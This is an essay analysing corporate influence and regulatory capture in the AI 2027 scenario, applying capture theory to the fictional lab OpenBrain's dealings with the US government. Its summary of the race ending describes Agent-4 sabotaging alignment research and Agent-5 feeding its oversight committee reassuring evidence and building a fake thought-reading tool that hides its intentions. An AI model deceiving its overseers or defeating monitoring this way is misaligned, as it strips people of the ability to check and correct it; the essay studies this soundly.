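# Lab influence over government, and capture of government by labs, in AI scenarios

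## What capture means, and what each side can use against the other

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a forecast, written as a month-by-month story, of how AI systems might come to outperform people at every mental task. In the story's February 2027, the leading American AI company, the fictional OpenBrain, shows its newest model to the government. Someone mentions the possibility of nationalizing the company, and a staffer drafts a memo of options. The president defers to his advisers, leaders of the tech industry, who argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

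That scene may show the industry getting the decision it wanted by placing its own people beside the president, or a president following good advice.

A scenario describes in detail one way the future could go, so that readers can examine and dispute its steps. Its author has to decide whether the company or the state prevails at each step, because that determines what happens next, including who holds the model, who may switch it off, and who learns of a danger. These choices can also matter outside fiction, because the officials a scenario depicts may read it. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

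Influence is any effect of a company on a public decision, including effects that are open, lawful and useful to the public. For example, a frontier company, or lab (a firm that develops the most capable AI models), influences the Pentagon when it reports a flaw in its own system. Capture is a lasting state in which public decisions serve a regulated industry rather than the public, because of that industry's own efforts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They think some industry participation is both inevitable and desirable, since it gives regulators expertise and a view into the technology, and they use the term capture only when that participation leads to policy that unjustly puts private interests above public ones.

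### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The modern theory of capture begins with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. He started from the state's power to coerce, which no citizen shares, and listed four things an industry may want from the state. The first is money. American airlines collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. The second is protection from new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The third is help in suppressing substitutes and supporting complements. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. The fourth is fixing prices that the firms could not hold up by themselves.

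In Stigler's oil example, import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. A powerful industry would still choose the quotas, because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

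Voters put up with this, on his account, because learning about each issue and acting on it takes more effort than it is worth to them. According to ProMarket (2021), he took part of this explanation from Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Olson argued that a small group of producers organizes more easily than a mass of consumers who each lose a little. Frontier AI fits that part of the theory well, with a handful of companies on one side and the whole public on the other.

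Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and a later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, who extended the theory, gives it a milder reading in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that on balance improve health or safety can still burden small firms more than large ones, as drug trials do and as the bank reforms of 2010 did, after which many smaller banks left the market. Requiring tests of every large AI model before release could likewise protect the public and leave the biggest labs with one less competitor, but that outcome would not show who wanted the rule or why.

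Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture: A Review*, uses a model with three tiers, such as a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and the legislature learns only what the agency reports. If the truth would cost the firm ten million dollars in profit, the firm can offer officials anything up to that sum, in cash or as a later job, to report that they found nothing. The legislature can respond by rewarding disclosure more than the firm can reward silence, or by reducing the profit the firm makes by keeping its costs secret. The review also covers revolving doors (the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with), lobbying through information, and coercive pressure on officials.

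Oversight of frontier AI can fail before an agency has any information to hide. If the agency cannot test a model, it knows only what the company has told it, so the company doesn't need to pay anyone to keep quiet.

### What it takes to prove capture

What counts as capture depends on how strict the definition is. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* credits Dal Bó with defining it as a process in which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. This definition does not separately require harm to the public. Under the stricter definition in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a single favour does not qualify, because capture must direct regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

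They derive a standard of proof from this. Anyone who alleges capture should first state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most allegations fail on the last requirement. Stigler advised researchers to deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss think this did lasting damage to the field. They cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so researchers who look for winners will almost certainly find some. Evidence of motive is just as weak. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone,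 since the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it records only a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to full proof, yet even there they are not satisfied that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

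They admit that such a high standard will miss some real cases, but accept this because they believe false alarms are more common. The standard may miss more cases for AI than it did for airlines, because the conversations that would reveal intent happen in private meetings or behind security clearances. Scenario writers can tell the reader what the chief executive wanted, which may be one reason capture is easier to recognize in fiction.

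The public interest is also hard to state. When Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what goals regulation should serve, they collected 14 different answers, from preventing harm to competitiveness and legal certainty. Anyone who describes the February 2027 scene as capture must first explain why nationalization, or some other step, would have served the public better, and the advisers' careers in the tech industry are not enough to show that.

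Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry pressure reduces the benefit of a regulation but leaves the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or wholly replace the rule. And it can work by removing rules. In what they call corrosive capture, firms get requirements loosened or left unenforced. One device is pre-emption, where a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter; federal bank regulators used it in the 1990s and early 2000s to free national banks from state mortgage laws. (Pre-emption can have perfectly good reasons, so the three-part test applies here as well.)

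That possibility complicates a popular remedy, which is to leave most new technology to the general law of contract, fraud and injury. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should do this because the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He may be right about who would shape the rules, but his remedy would give a company that wanted no rules what it wanted. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak or absent rules more than rules that shut out competitors.

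### Capture without bribes or bad faith

An official can serve an industry while believing that he serves the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In his account, as ProMarket summarizes it, banks convinced regulators before the 2008 financial crisis that deregulation was good for everyone. Regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people whose wealth or intellect gives them standing, and people they know socially. A technology adviser who has spent twenty years among founders and investors can come to believe, without being told by any of them, that government would ruin a good company.

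Cultural capture is hard to tell apart from ordinary conviction. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, calls the distinction between cultural capture and "plain old ideology" the hard part of writing his paper. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have more causes than are needed to explain them and data on which regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss grant that an official may not know how far industry has shaped his thinking, but they still require evidence that firms set out to shape it for their own benefit and that the public lost as a result. A shared outlook is therefore, at most, a reason to investigate further.

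In information capture, companies shape what officials know. Wei and colleagues divide it into three practices. Companies set the agenda, so that officials discuss some dangers and overlook others. They manage information by releasing favourable examples and withholding awkward details about training data or tests. They also submit more material than an office can read. One former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics, because the other side knows the numbers and can always produce more.

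Some of this dependence would exist even if every executive acted in good faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only a frontier model's developer can take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security holes, monitoring use for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release. Information dependence, officials' reliance on a company to learn what its systems can do, therefore arises because the company possesses the model. It becomes evidence of capture when the company exploits it to move policy against the public interest.

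### What companies can grant or withhold

Leverage is anything one side needs and the other can grant or withhold. The labs' main leverage is information. This leverage weakens if a government builds its own testing staff or gets the same facts from a rival company or a defector.

Independent experts are also scarce. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, when few credible authorities worked outside the companies. An agency that wants expertise may have to hire from the labs, and its staff may expect to work there later. Recruits from the labs bring knowledge and possibly old loyalties, and only their decisions can show which mattered more.

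Money influences politicians through campaign donations and super PACs, which are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Candidates can change position simply because they expect money to be spent against them. However, companies cannot lawfully buy a particular official act, and AI money may face opposition from other donors or from voters.

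A company's products also give it leverage over a government, because an army or intelligence service that has built its work around one firm's model would be harmed by losing access. In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense regards OpenBrain's model as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and the company leads its competitors by three to nine months. With that lead, a refusal to supply the model would be a serious threat, but it would be much less serious if the government could switch to one of three equally good suppliers.

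Wei and colleagues report that corporate representatives regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win an arms race with China. The claim may be true, self-serving or both. Unlike most of the companies' means of influence, it is also one the government can use against them, because a race that important gives the state reason to take charge of the companies. After Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in the scenario, the White House tightens its control over the company and adds military and intelligence personnel to its security team.

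### What the government can use

The government's main instruments, apart from the Defense Production Act, work roughly as follows.

| Instrument | How it works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | An agency buys on stated conditions, such as security clearances, and can usually end the contract when it likes. | The company can decline the work and forgo the money. |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The Pentagon finds that a supplier poses a risk of sabotage or subversion and restricts its products in defence work. | The power concerns defence procurement and gives no general authority over the supplier's other sales. |
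| Export controls | The Commerce Department requires a licence to send listed chips, software or technology abroad. | Most of what a company sells and does at home falls outside them. |
| Antitrust | The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission sues to block a merger or end a monopoly. | The government must persuade a court, which can take years. |
| Investigation | Agencies and congressional committees demand documents and testimony. | A company can contest a demand, and an inquiry alone imposes no new rule. |
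| Power and permits | Federal agencies license nuclear plants, regulate interstate transmission and control building on federal land. | States and localities decide much of where data centres and power plants go. |

A government can also use several of these to reward a lab. A permit or an export licence is worth a great deal to a company short of electricity or customers. Antitrust can also help labs as well as hurt them. Ball notes that labs risk breaking competition law if they share safety information with each other, and a government body could act as the go-between they need.

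The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defence. Under Title I, he can require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities. Other parts let the government lend money or guarantee purchases to expand supply, demand information about an industry, and protect approved agreements between competitors from antitrust suits. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

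A priority order under the Act suits goods that a company already sells. The regulations let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, and in general for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The own-use exception could matter a good deal for a model that a company keeps in-house, as OpenBrain does with its best ones. It is even less clear whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model the way the government wants.

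*AI 2027* gives the DPA a larger role. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the plan would have to rely on a broad reading of the allocation power. The losing companies would surely sue, citing the 1952 steel case, in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. No company in Stigler's article receives so large a benefit, but the benefit does not prove that OpenBrain brought the plan about. In the scenario, officials devise it out of fear of China.

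Outright nationalization would ordinarily need an act of Congress, and the Constitution would require compensation, but the threat of it can work without either. Futurism reported a warning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, that an industry which takes white-collar jobs and spurns the military will bring nationalization on itself. Governments can also get much of what they want through soft nationalization, which is control through contracts, orders and joint management without ownership. According to AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has its contract because the government wants more control over the company and the company's leaders want to keep the president's favour.

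### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to a scene in a scenario and to an episode in Washington:

1. What did each side want beforehand?
2. Who held the information?
3. What could each side withhold?
4. Whose preference prevailed?

The question about prior wishes matters most, because without it nobody can tell persuasion from agreement. Answering it takes evidence from before the two sides met, such as a speech, a draft rule or a vote. Information and leverage then suggest how one side might have influenced the other. It is often harder than it looks to tell whose preference prevailed, since a company may win the main decision but lose on the conditions attached to it. The four questions don't cover whether the public gained, so a charge of capture still needs the argument about the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require.

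Agreement between an official and a lab is weak evidence of capture, as an invented case shows. A lab called Northlight asks for a permit to build a power plant beside its data centre. The official in charge published an article five years ago calling for faster permits for all power plants, and her own engineers forecast a shortage. She approves the application, and Northlight's executives take her to dinner. This looks bad, and the dinner may break an ethics rule, but she would have approved the plant without meeting the executives, so they have not changed policy.

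Suppose instead that she had planned to charge data centres for new power lines, and that her office had no forecast of its own. Northlight gives her one that shows a severe shortage, although its internal figures show none, and says it will build abroad unless she drops the charge. She drops it and signs the same permit. This time the company has deliberately replaced her preference with its own, using information only it had. This becomes capture if her office keeps waiving the charge for every lab that asks, relying on the labs' own forecasts, while households pay for the lines. She may believe throughout that she is preventing a power shortage.

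## AI 2027: how OpenBrain gets its way with the president

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027* by starting in 2025 and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They restarted the draft many times. Up to the end of 2026, they could extend measured trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI Futures Project warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that, and almost all of OpenBrain's dealings with the president happen in this later period. There was no trend to extend for how a president treats such a company, so the writers relied on their own judgment, interviews with experts and tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis.

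OpenBrain numbers its models, from Agent-1 in late 2025 to Agent-5 in November 2027, and uses each one to help build the next. Its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on at almost full speed, and in the slowdown ending, it stops to rebuild its models more safely.

### The 250 people who know

By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and evade detection. The company decides not to release it. Only about 200 people at the company and 50 in the government know the model's full capabilities, apart from the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain.

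The government is at a greater disadvantage than the four-to-one ratio suggests, because only five of its 50 officials come from the US AI Safety Institute, the body that exists to test such models. The other 45 presumably learn about Agent-2 mainly from OpenBrain's briefings. Fifteen of them work in the White House, and ten each come from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Nobody on the list comes from Congress or the courts. On OpenBrain's side, 140 people work on making the model more capable and ten work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

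OpenBrain deliberately tells few people what it is doing. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that safety researchers had long called automated AI research the most important dangerous capability, because humans would struggle to keep up with it. The company uses this warning to justify not informing the public.

The British government does worse than the American one. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. Britain therefore learns nothing about models that OpenBrain uses only in-house, and the story gives it no way to contest the definition.

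### February to July: briefing the president and beating the rivals

In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute. It does this out of caution, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now" and might find out anyway and resent the secrecy. At this point the president has most of the leverage.

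In a single note, Kokotajlo and Lifland dismiss Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. They also say a friendly White House could cut red tape for OpenBrain, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down the company's competitors.

Much depends on this note, and the scenario gives some reason to doubt it. In its August section, AI 2027 concedes that lawsuits could make it very hard for the president to take data centres from other companies. This means that courts too weak to stop OpenBrain in February can obstruct the president six months later. Both claims can be true, because a company that loses its data centres has an obvious case to bring, while hardly anyone outside the 250 knows enough about Agent-2 to sue over it. But in that case secrecy protects OpenBrain from the courts, and one well-placed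 leak could expose it to lawsuits.

The president's refusal to nationalize OpenBrain is weaker evidence of corporate power than it first appears, because most of the cabinet already thinks the idea premature before he turns to his advisers. AI 2027 doesn't record what he thought beforehand. OpenBrain gets the result it presumably wanted, but the advisers may only have confirmed the majority view.

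In July, the trailing American companies release models almost as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They can see that they are losing, so they push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain has enough support from the president. This differs from the pattern Stigler expected, in which established firms seek protection from newcomers. The trailing companies' warnings about OpenBrain might be sound, but they would also serve the companies' own interests. AI 2027 does not explain how OpenBrain won the president over, which is the part that matters most for a study of influence.

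OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get it only a week before the public does. One of them retrains it on data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs what look like effective instructions for making one. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, and no official in the story asks it to wait, so readers can't tell whether the company overrode the government or acted first.

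### August: the president asks whether the AIs are loyal

By August the White House has grasped how fast AI is improving, and the president is worried. He is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he suspects the AIs might be doing the same. He asks whether they are really on America's side and whether the military can safely build them into its command systems. OpenBrain tells him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

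Its own researchers could not honestly have been so sure. In April they were unable to set the models' goals directly and disagreed about what the models were trying to do, with no way to check. When they corrected bad behaviour, they could not tell whether they had fixed the cause. None of this doubt reaches the president in the company's answer. Of all the scenes before the story splits, this one comes closest to information capture, because the company knows of a serious uncertainty and leaves it out. (The executives may well believe what they tell him. The general attitude inside OpenBrain is that its methods work well enough in practice and that the doubters must prove otherwise.)

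The government also has successes, nearly all in security. In May its contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. In August it orders the company to restrict its internet connections further, and its wiretaps on employees catch the last Chinese spy. The military and intelligence staff who joined the security team after the theft of Agent-2 remain. Officials and the company also agree on an emergency system for shutting down data centres if anything suspicious happens.

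Some of these measures leave the government less informed. The clearance process pushes out employees who sympathize with AI safety, since they might become whistleblowers. These employees were also the most likely to tell an official that OpenBrain did not understand its own models.

The wiretaps raise a problem for the plot. In September, Agent-3 and some of the company's other monitoring tools find signs that Agent-4 is deceptive and is sabotaging alignment research, and the alignment team writes a memo about it. The government has staff inside OpenBrain, 50 officials in the inner circle and microphones on the employees, yet the story never shows it learning of the memo before the newspapers do. That could happen if the wiretaps are used only to catch Chinese spies. But a government that can wiretap a company has some independent access to what its researchers think, and AI 2027 makes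 little use of that access.

### October: the Oversight Committee

A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress sends subpoenas to executives, officials and members of the alignment team, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Officials were already nervous. They fear that the AI is misaligned, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that the company's aims may diverge from those of the United States.

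The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which several government employees and the company's leaders jointly manage OpenBrain. Worried researchers can now make their case for shutting down Agent-4 directly to officials for the first time. But the experts on both sides all come from OpenBrain, and the chief executive, while pretending to be neutral, proposes the compromise, which is to give Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring and continue at nearly full speed.

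AI 2027 doesn't make clear whether executives or officials control the committee. Both endings begin with a 6–4 vote, which implies ten members, but the story doesn't specify how many belong to each group or how anyone voted. Six executives could have outvoted four officials, or both groups could have split.

The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest intensely. This is the employees' biggest victory over the government, and oddly, it comes when the company needs them least. By June, most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful. The best researchers still matter, so a walkout could do some harm, and a public fight would embarrass a White House that wants to look in control. But a president who had already put soldiers and spies inside OpenBrain might have replaced the chief executive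 anyway.

### The race ending: from the company to the machine

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders convince themselves too easily that they have dealt with the danger. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's purposes.

Agent-5 has read the company's messages and email, so it can tell what evidence would make the committee stop or relax, and it arranges for the committee to see only the reassuring kind. It also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test but reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. The committee then grants Agent-5 more freedom.

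In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public supports negotiating. When OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods, and development continues.

The executives may not have needed to persuade the president, though his nod is probably the most obvious sign of capture. In August, his administration already preferred widening America's lead to signing treaties, and Chinese approaches to US diplomats had led nowhere. The executives are also unknowingly misinforming him, because Agent-5 has deceived them about whether the AI is safe, and winning the race on these terms will destroy their company along with everything else.

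From December, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. It gives better and faster advice than any human. It also arranges deals between officials, for example by telling one what a certain senator wants and suggesting a trade. People who refuse to use it lose influence to rivals who do. Within a few months it will know everything important inside OpenBrain and the US government, and its users will dread losing it.

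The AI now uses the labs' own means of leverage, information and a product that officials cannot do without, for its own ends. By mid-2028 the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations. By 2029 most people could not resist it even if they wanted to, because they are too dependent on it and their political institutions are "too thoroughly captured". In 2030 a successor AI kills almost everyone.

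Carpenter and Moss's definition doesn't fit this outcome, since it requires an industry to bend policy toward its own interest, and here the people in the industry die along with the public. OpenBrain's earlier influence still matters because it gives Agent-5 access to the government. In an appendix on persuasion, AI Futures Project says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If that is right, the disaster depends less on superhuman persuasion than on officials who already trust OpenBrain.

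### The slowdown ending: a law that works by consent

In the slowdown ending, the committee again votes 6–4, this time to slow down, because of public pressure and its own fears. Before shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain cuts the link through which its copies share their thoughts and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who catch isolated copies telling contradictory lies. This finally gives the company enough evidence to stop using Agent-4, though AI 2027 adds that most people would have needed far less. OpenBrain's leaders thus keep a large say over the shutdown even after a vote they didn't win.

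OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, and the president looks for a way to protect it. He uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five largest trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power, as planned in August.

In the main text this looks like an exercise of state power, but the notes show how much it depends on the agreement of the other companies' chief executives. When officials first draw up the plan in August, Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that resistance from those executives would make it "a huge political and legal nightmare". They suggest that the government might buy the executives off by bringing them in, and in November it does. According to a further note, the leaders do not sue, and they accept token payments for their computing power instead of demanding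 enormous sums. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governing structure.

The president is therefore using a compulsory power on people who have already agreed to it. That may be good politics, and it avoids a court defeat like President Truman's over the steel mills, but it is poor evidence that a government can direct unwilling companies. The scenario also leaves out the shareholders, who would have good reason to sue when their chief executive gives up valuable assets for a token price and personally gains a say in decisions.

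The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve changes to the Spec, the document that sets the AIs' goals and specifies whom they obey. The committee's formal orders outrank those of any individual leader. Every member can read every conversation with the models, so that nobody can secretly ask a superhuman AI how to get rid of the others.

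These rules respond to fears on both sides. In "AI 2027", an executive tempted to seize control tells himself that the president will soon make the AIs personally loyal to the president, while a president with the same temptation tells himself that nobody voted for the chief executive. Neither commands the other, because each can veto a change to the AIs' instructions.

The people excluded from these decisions lose out. In March 2028 the committee must decide whether to let the sitting government use its AI for campaign advice. It settles on equal access for both parties, partly from idealism and partly because any member could expose an unfair arrangement. Later that year the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI. The vice president replies that Congress would be much too slow, which is the reason AI 2027 itself gave for leaving Congress out in February 2027.

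AI 2027's writers told Lawfare that the committee ends up in control because its members choose the AIs' goals. By that point, industry and government are no longer clearly separate, and a small group from both holds power over everyone else. An appendix finds it plausible that the members then hand power back to democratic institutions, but also that they use the AIs to subvert democracy and keep their power.

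### Counting the decisions

Fifteen decisions in the story show enough of both sides to put the four questions to them.

| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2027: nationalize OpenBrain? | One official raised it and others thought it premature; the company presumably opposed it | OpenBrain | Company: a cyberwarfare advantage. President: favours and freedom to operate | Company |
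| Feb: tighter security, then military and intelligence staff | Government: no thefts. Company: safety without slower research | OpenBrain on its systems, agencies on spies | Government: the contract and its goodwill | State |
| May: security clearances | Government: no spies. Company: presumably to keep its staff | Agencies | Government: the contract. Company: staff it could mostly spare | State |
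| July: regulation to slow OpenBrain | Rivals for, OpenBrain against | OpenBrain | Company: the lead over China. President: his support | Company |
| Aug: are the AIs loyal? | President: a reliable answer. Company: his trust | OpenBrain | Company: its doubts. President: military use | Company |
| Aug: wiretaps and fewer internet connections | Government: secrecy. Company: no stated view | Agencies | Government: the contract and its goodwill | State |
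| Aug: emergency shutdown system | Both wanted one | Shared | Each needed the other's help | Neither (agreed) |
| Oct: create the Oversight Committee | White House: more control. Company: no stated view | OpenBrain, until the leak | Government: the contract. Company: its cooperation | State |
| Oct: replace the chief executive? | White House considered it; employees opposed it | Both | Employees: their work | Company |
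| Race, Oct: keep using Agent-4? | Chief executive: near-full speed. Worried researchers: a stop | OpenBrain's researchers and Agent-4 | Committee: permission | Company |
| Race, Nov: accept China's offer of a pause? | Most of the public for talks, OpenBrain against | Agent-5 | Company: the promise of victory. President: his consent | Company |
| Race, Dec onward: whose advice to follow? | Officials: good advice. Agent-5: power | Agent-5 | Agent-5: its help. Officials: electricity, for a while | Neither (Agent-5) |
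| Slowdown, Oct: keep using Agent-4? | The same split, with more public pressure | OpenBrain's researchers and Agent-4 | Committee: permission | Neither (divided committee) |
| Slowdown, Nov: merge the rivals into OpenBrain | President: computing power. Rivals' leaders: to keep power | Each knew its own position | Rivals: consent. President: seats | Neither (bargain) |
| Slowdown, March 2028: AI advice for the election | Some members: help for the government. Others: equal access | The committee | Members: their silence | Neither (equal access) |

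The company prevails in six of these fifteen decisions, the state in four and neither in five. On the path to the race ending, the company wins six of twelve decisions, the state wins four and neither wins the other two. On the path to the slowdown ending, each result occurs four times. Both critics and admirers call the story one of captured government, but by this count that description only partly fits the race ending and doesn't fit the slowdown ending.

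The totals shouldn't carry much weight, because they would change if we counted the wiretaps and internet restrictions separately or left out the shutdown system. The kinds of decisions each side wins are more informative. The state decides who may enter the building, which cables leave it and whose phones to tap, while OpenBrain decides, or strongly influences, how fast to develop AI, who runs the company and what the president believes about the model. The state gains a say over the technology itself only through the Oversight Committee.

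Three of the government's four successes also require little sacrifice from OpenBrain. Its executives had worried about security since early 2026, although they mostly blocked their security team from taking measures that would slow research. The government pushes them further in a direction they had already chosen. In AI 2027, it never imposes a lasting measure that OpenBrain strongly resists.

### Why the wins come together

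Before AI 2027 splits into its two endings, four decisions go OpenBrain's way: it stays private, the regulation its rivals want fails, the president accepts its assurance about alignment, and its chief executive keeps his job. Whether this takes too much luck to be plausible depends on how the decisions are connected, which some invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose OpenBrain has an 80% chance of prevailing in each of the four decisions. If the decisions are independent, its chance of winning all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Now suppose they all depend on one thing, such as whether the president believes that any delay would hand the future to China. OpenBrain wins all four if he believes it and loses all four if he doesn't. If there is an 80% chance that he believes it, OpenBrain still has an 80% chance of winning each decision, but its chance of winning all four is now 80% too.

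A common cause also makes OpenBrain more likely to lose all four decisions, raising the chance from 1 in 625 if the decisions were independent to 1 in 5.

The story is closer to the second case but doesn't fully match it. In August the White House believes that it must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China. That belief would also help explain why it won't nationalize OpenBrain or let rivals slow it. The chief executive, however, keeps the job because employees protest. If one cause settles three of the decisions and the fourth is independent, the chance that OpenBrain wins all four is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

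So anyone who doubts that fear of China would decide these disputes has reason to doubt most of OpenBrain's victories. But the idea that it would isn't far-fetched. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

### The charge that the merger is a business plan

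One critic argues that the use of the DPA reads like a business plan for OpenAI, which OpenBrain closely resembles and where Kokotajlo used to work. A government that closes a company's competitors and lets it absorb their hardware and staff would help that company enormously. The critic sees the same slant in other assumptions, including the race with China, which gives a lab a reason to ask for public money and light regulation.

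The critic argues that people who spend years inside a company hear mostly the facts and assumptions that favour it, and may go on believing them after they leave. This is close to Kwak's idea of cultural capture, applied to forecasters instead of regulators, and it is just as hard to prove. The critic doesn't allege bribery, and accepts that Kokotajlo is sincere, since he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and has called for stricter oversight of AI companies.

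Defenders of the scenario replied that most of its main authors never worked at an AI lab, and that Kokotajlo was willing to give up a great deal of equity to keep his freedom to speak. One person who knew him before he joined OpenAI recalls that he already held broadly similar views. Another defender replied that the plot would work with any company in the lead, and that the rivals could join a merged project where each checks the others' work. The critic thinks getting the rivals' researchers as well as their computers makes the deal better for OpenBrain.

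Kokotajlo and Lifland hope that what AI 2027 depicts does not happen. AI Futures Project does not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though it does think that slowing down is better than racing.

OpenBrain's gain from the merger is weak evidence of why AI 2027 includes it, for the same reason that Carpenter and Moss reject inferring a law's purpose from who gains by it. The terms are also less generous than the critic suggests. A company writing its own business plan would ask for its rivals' computers without their chief executives, but OpenBrain has to share control with those executives and with the president. The August contingency plan fits the charge much better. The criticism does point to a weak spot in the November deal, the price. Five companies give up the most valuable asset in the world for token payments, and the plot depends on their doing so within weeks.

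Kokotajlo has since said that he and his colleagues consider the government in *AI 2027* incompetent, and captured or controlled like a puppet by corporate lobbyists. He added that they were working on a branch of the scenario with a competent government.

This statement goes further than the published story, where the lobbying happens mostly out of sight and the president often acts for his own reasons. OpenBrain wins partly because the writers had judged the quality of the government before they worked out any scene. Readers who share that judgment will find the events plausible, but the story is not independent evidence that real officials would give way.

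## Scenarios in which a company or its chief executive overtakes the state

The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from October 2025, is a variant of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain's chief executive takes power. He does not rule the country in either of the original endings. Alex Kastner, who wrote the variant, kept the company, the models and the dates, but assumed that developers can reliably give AIs the goals they intend.

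If the AIs don't take over by themselves, members of the team guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely, the overall chance would be between 1.4% and 14%. The team's estimates would be higher if they also counted a small group seizing power. In the introduction to a repost of the story, Kastner describes it as one of a few versions that seem to him about equally likely.

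### How the chief executive gets control of the AIs

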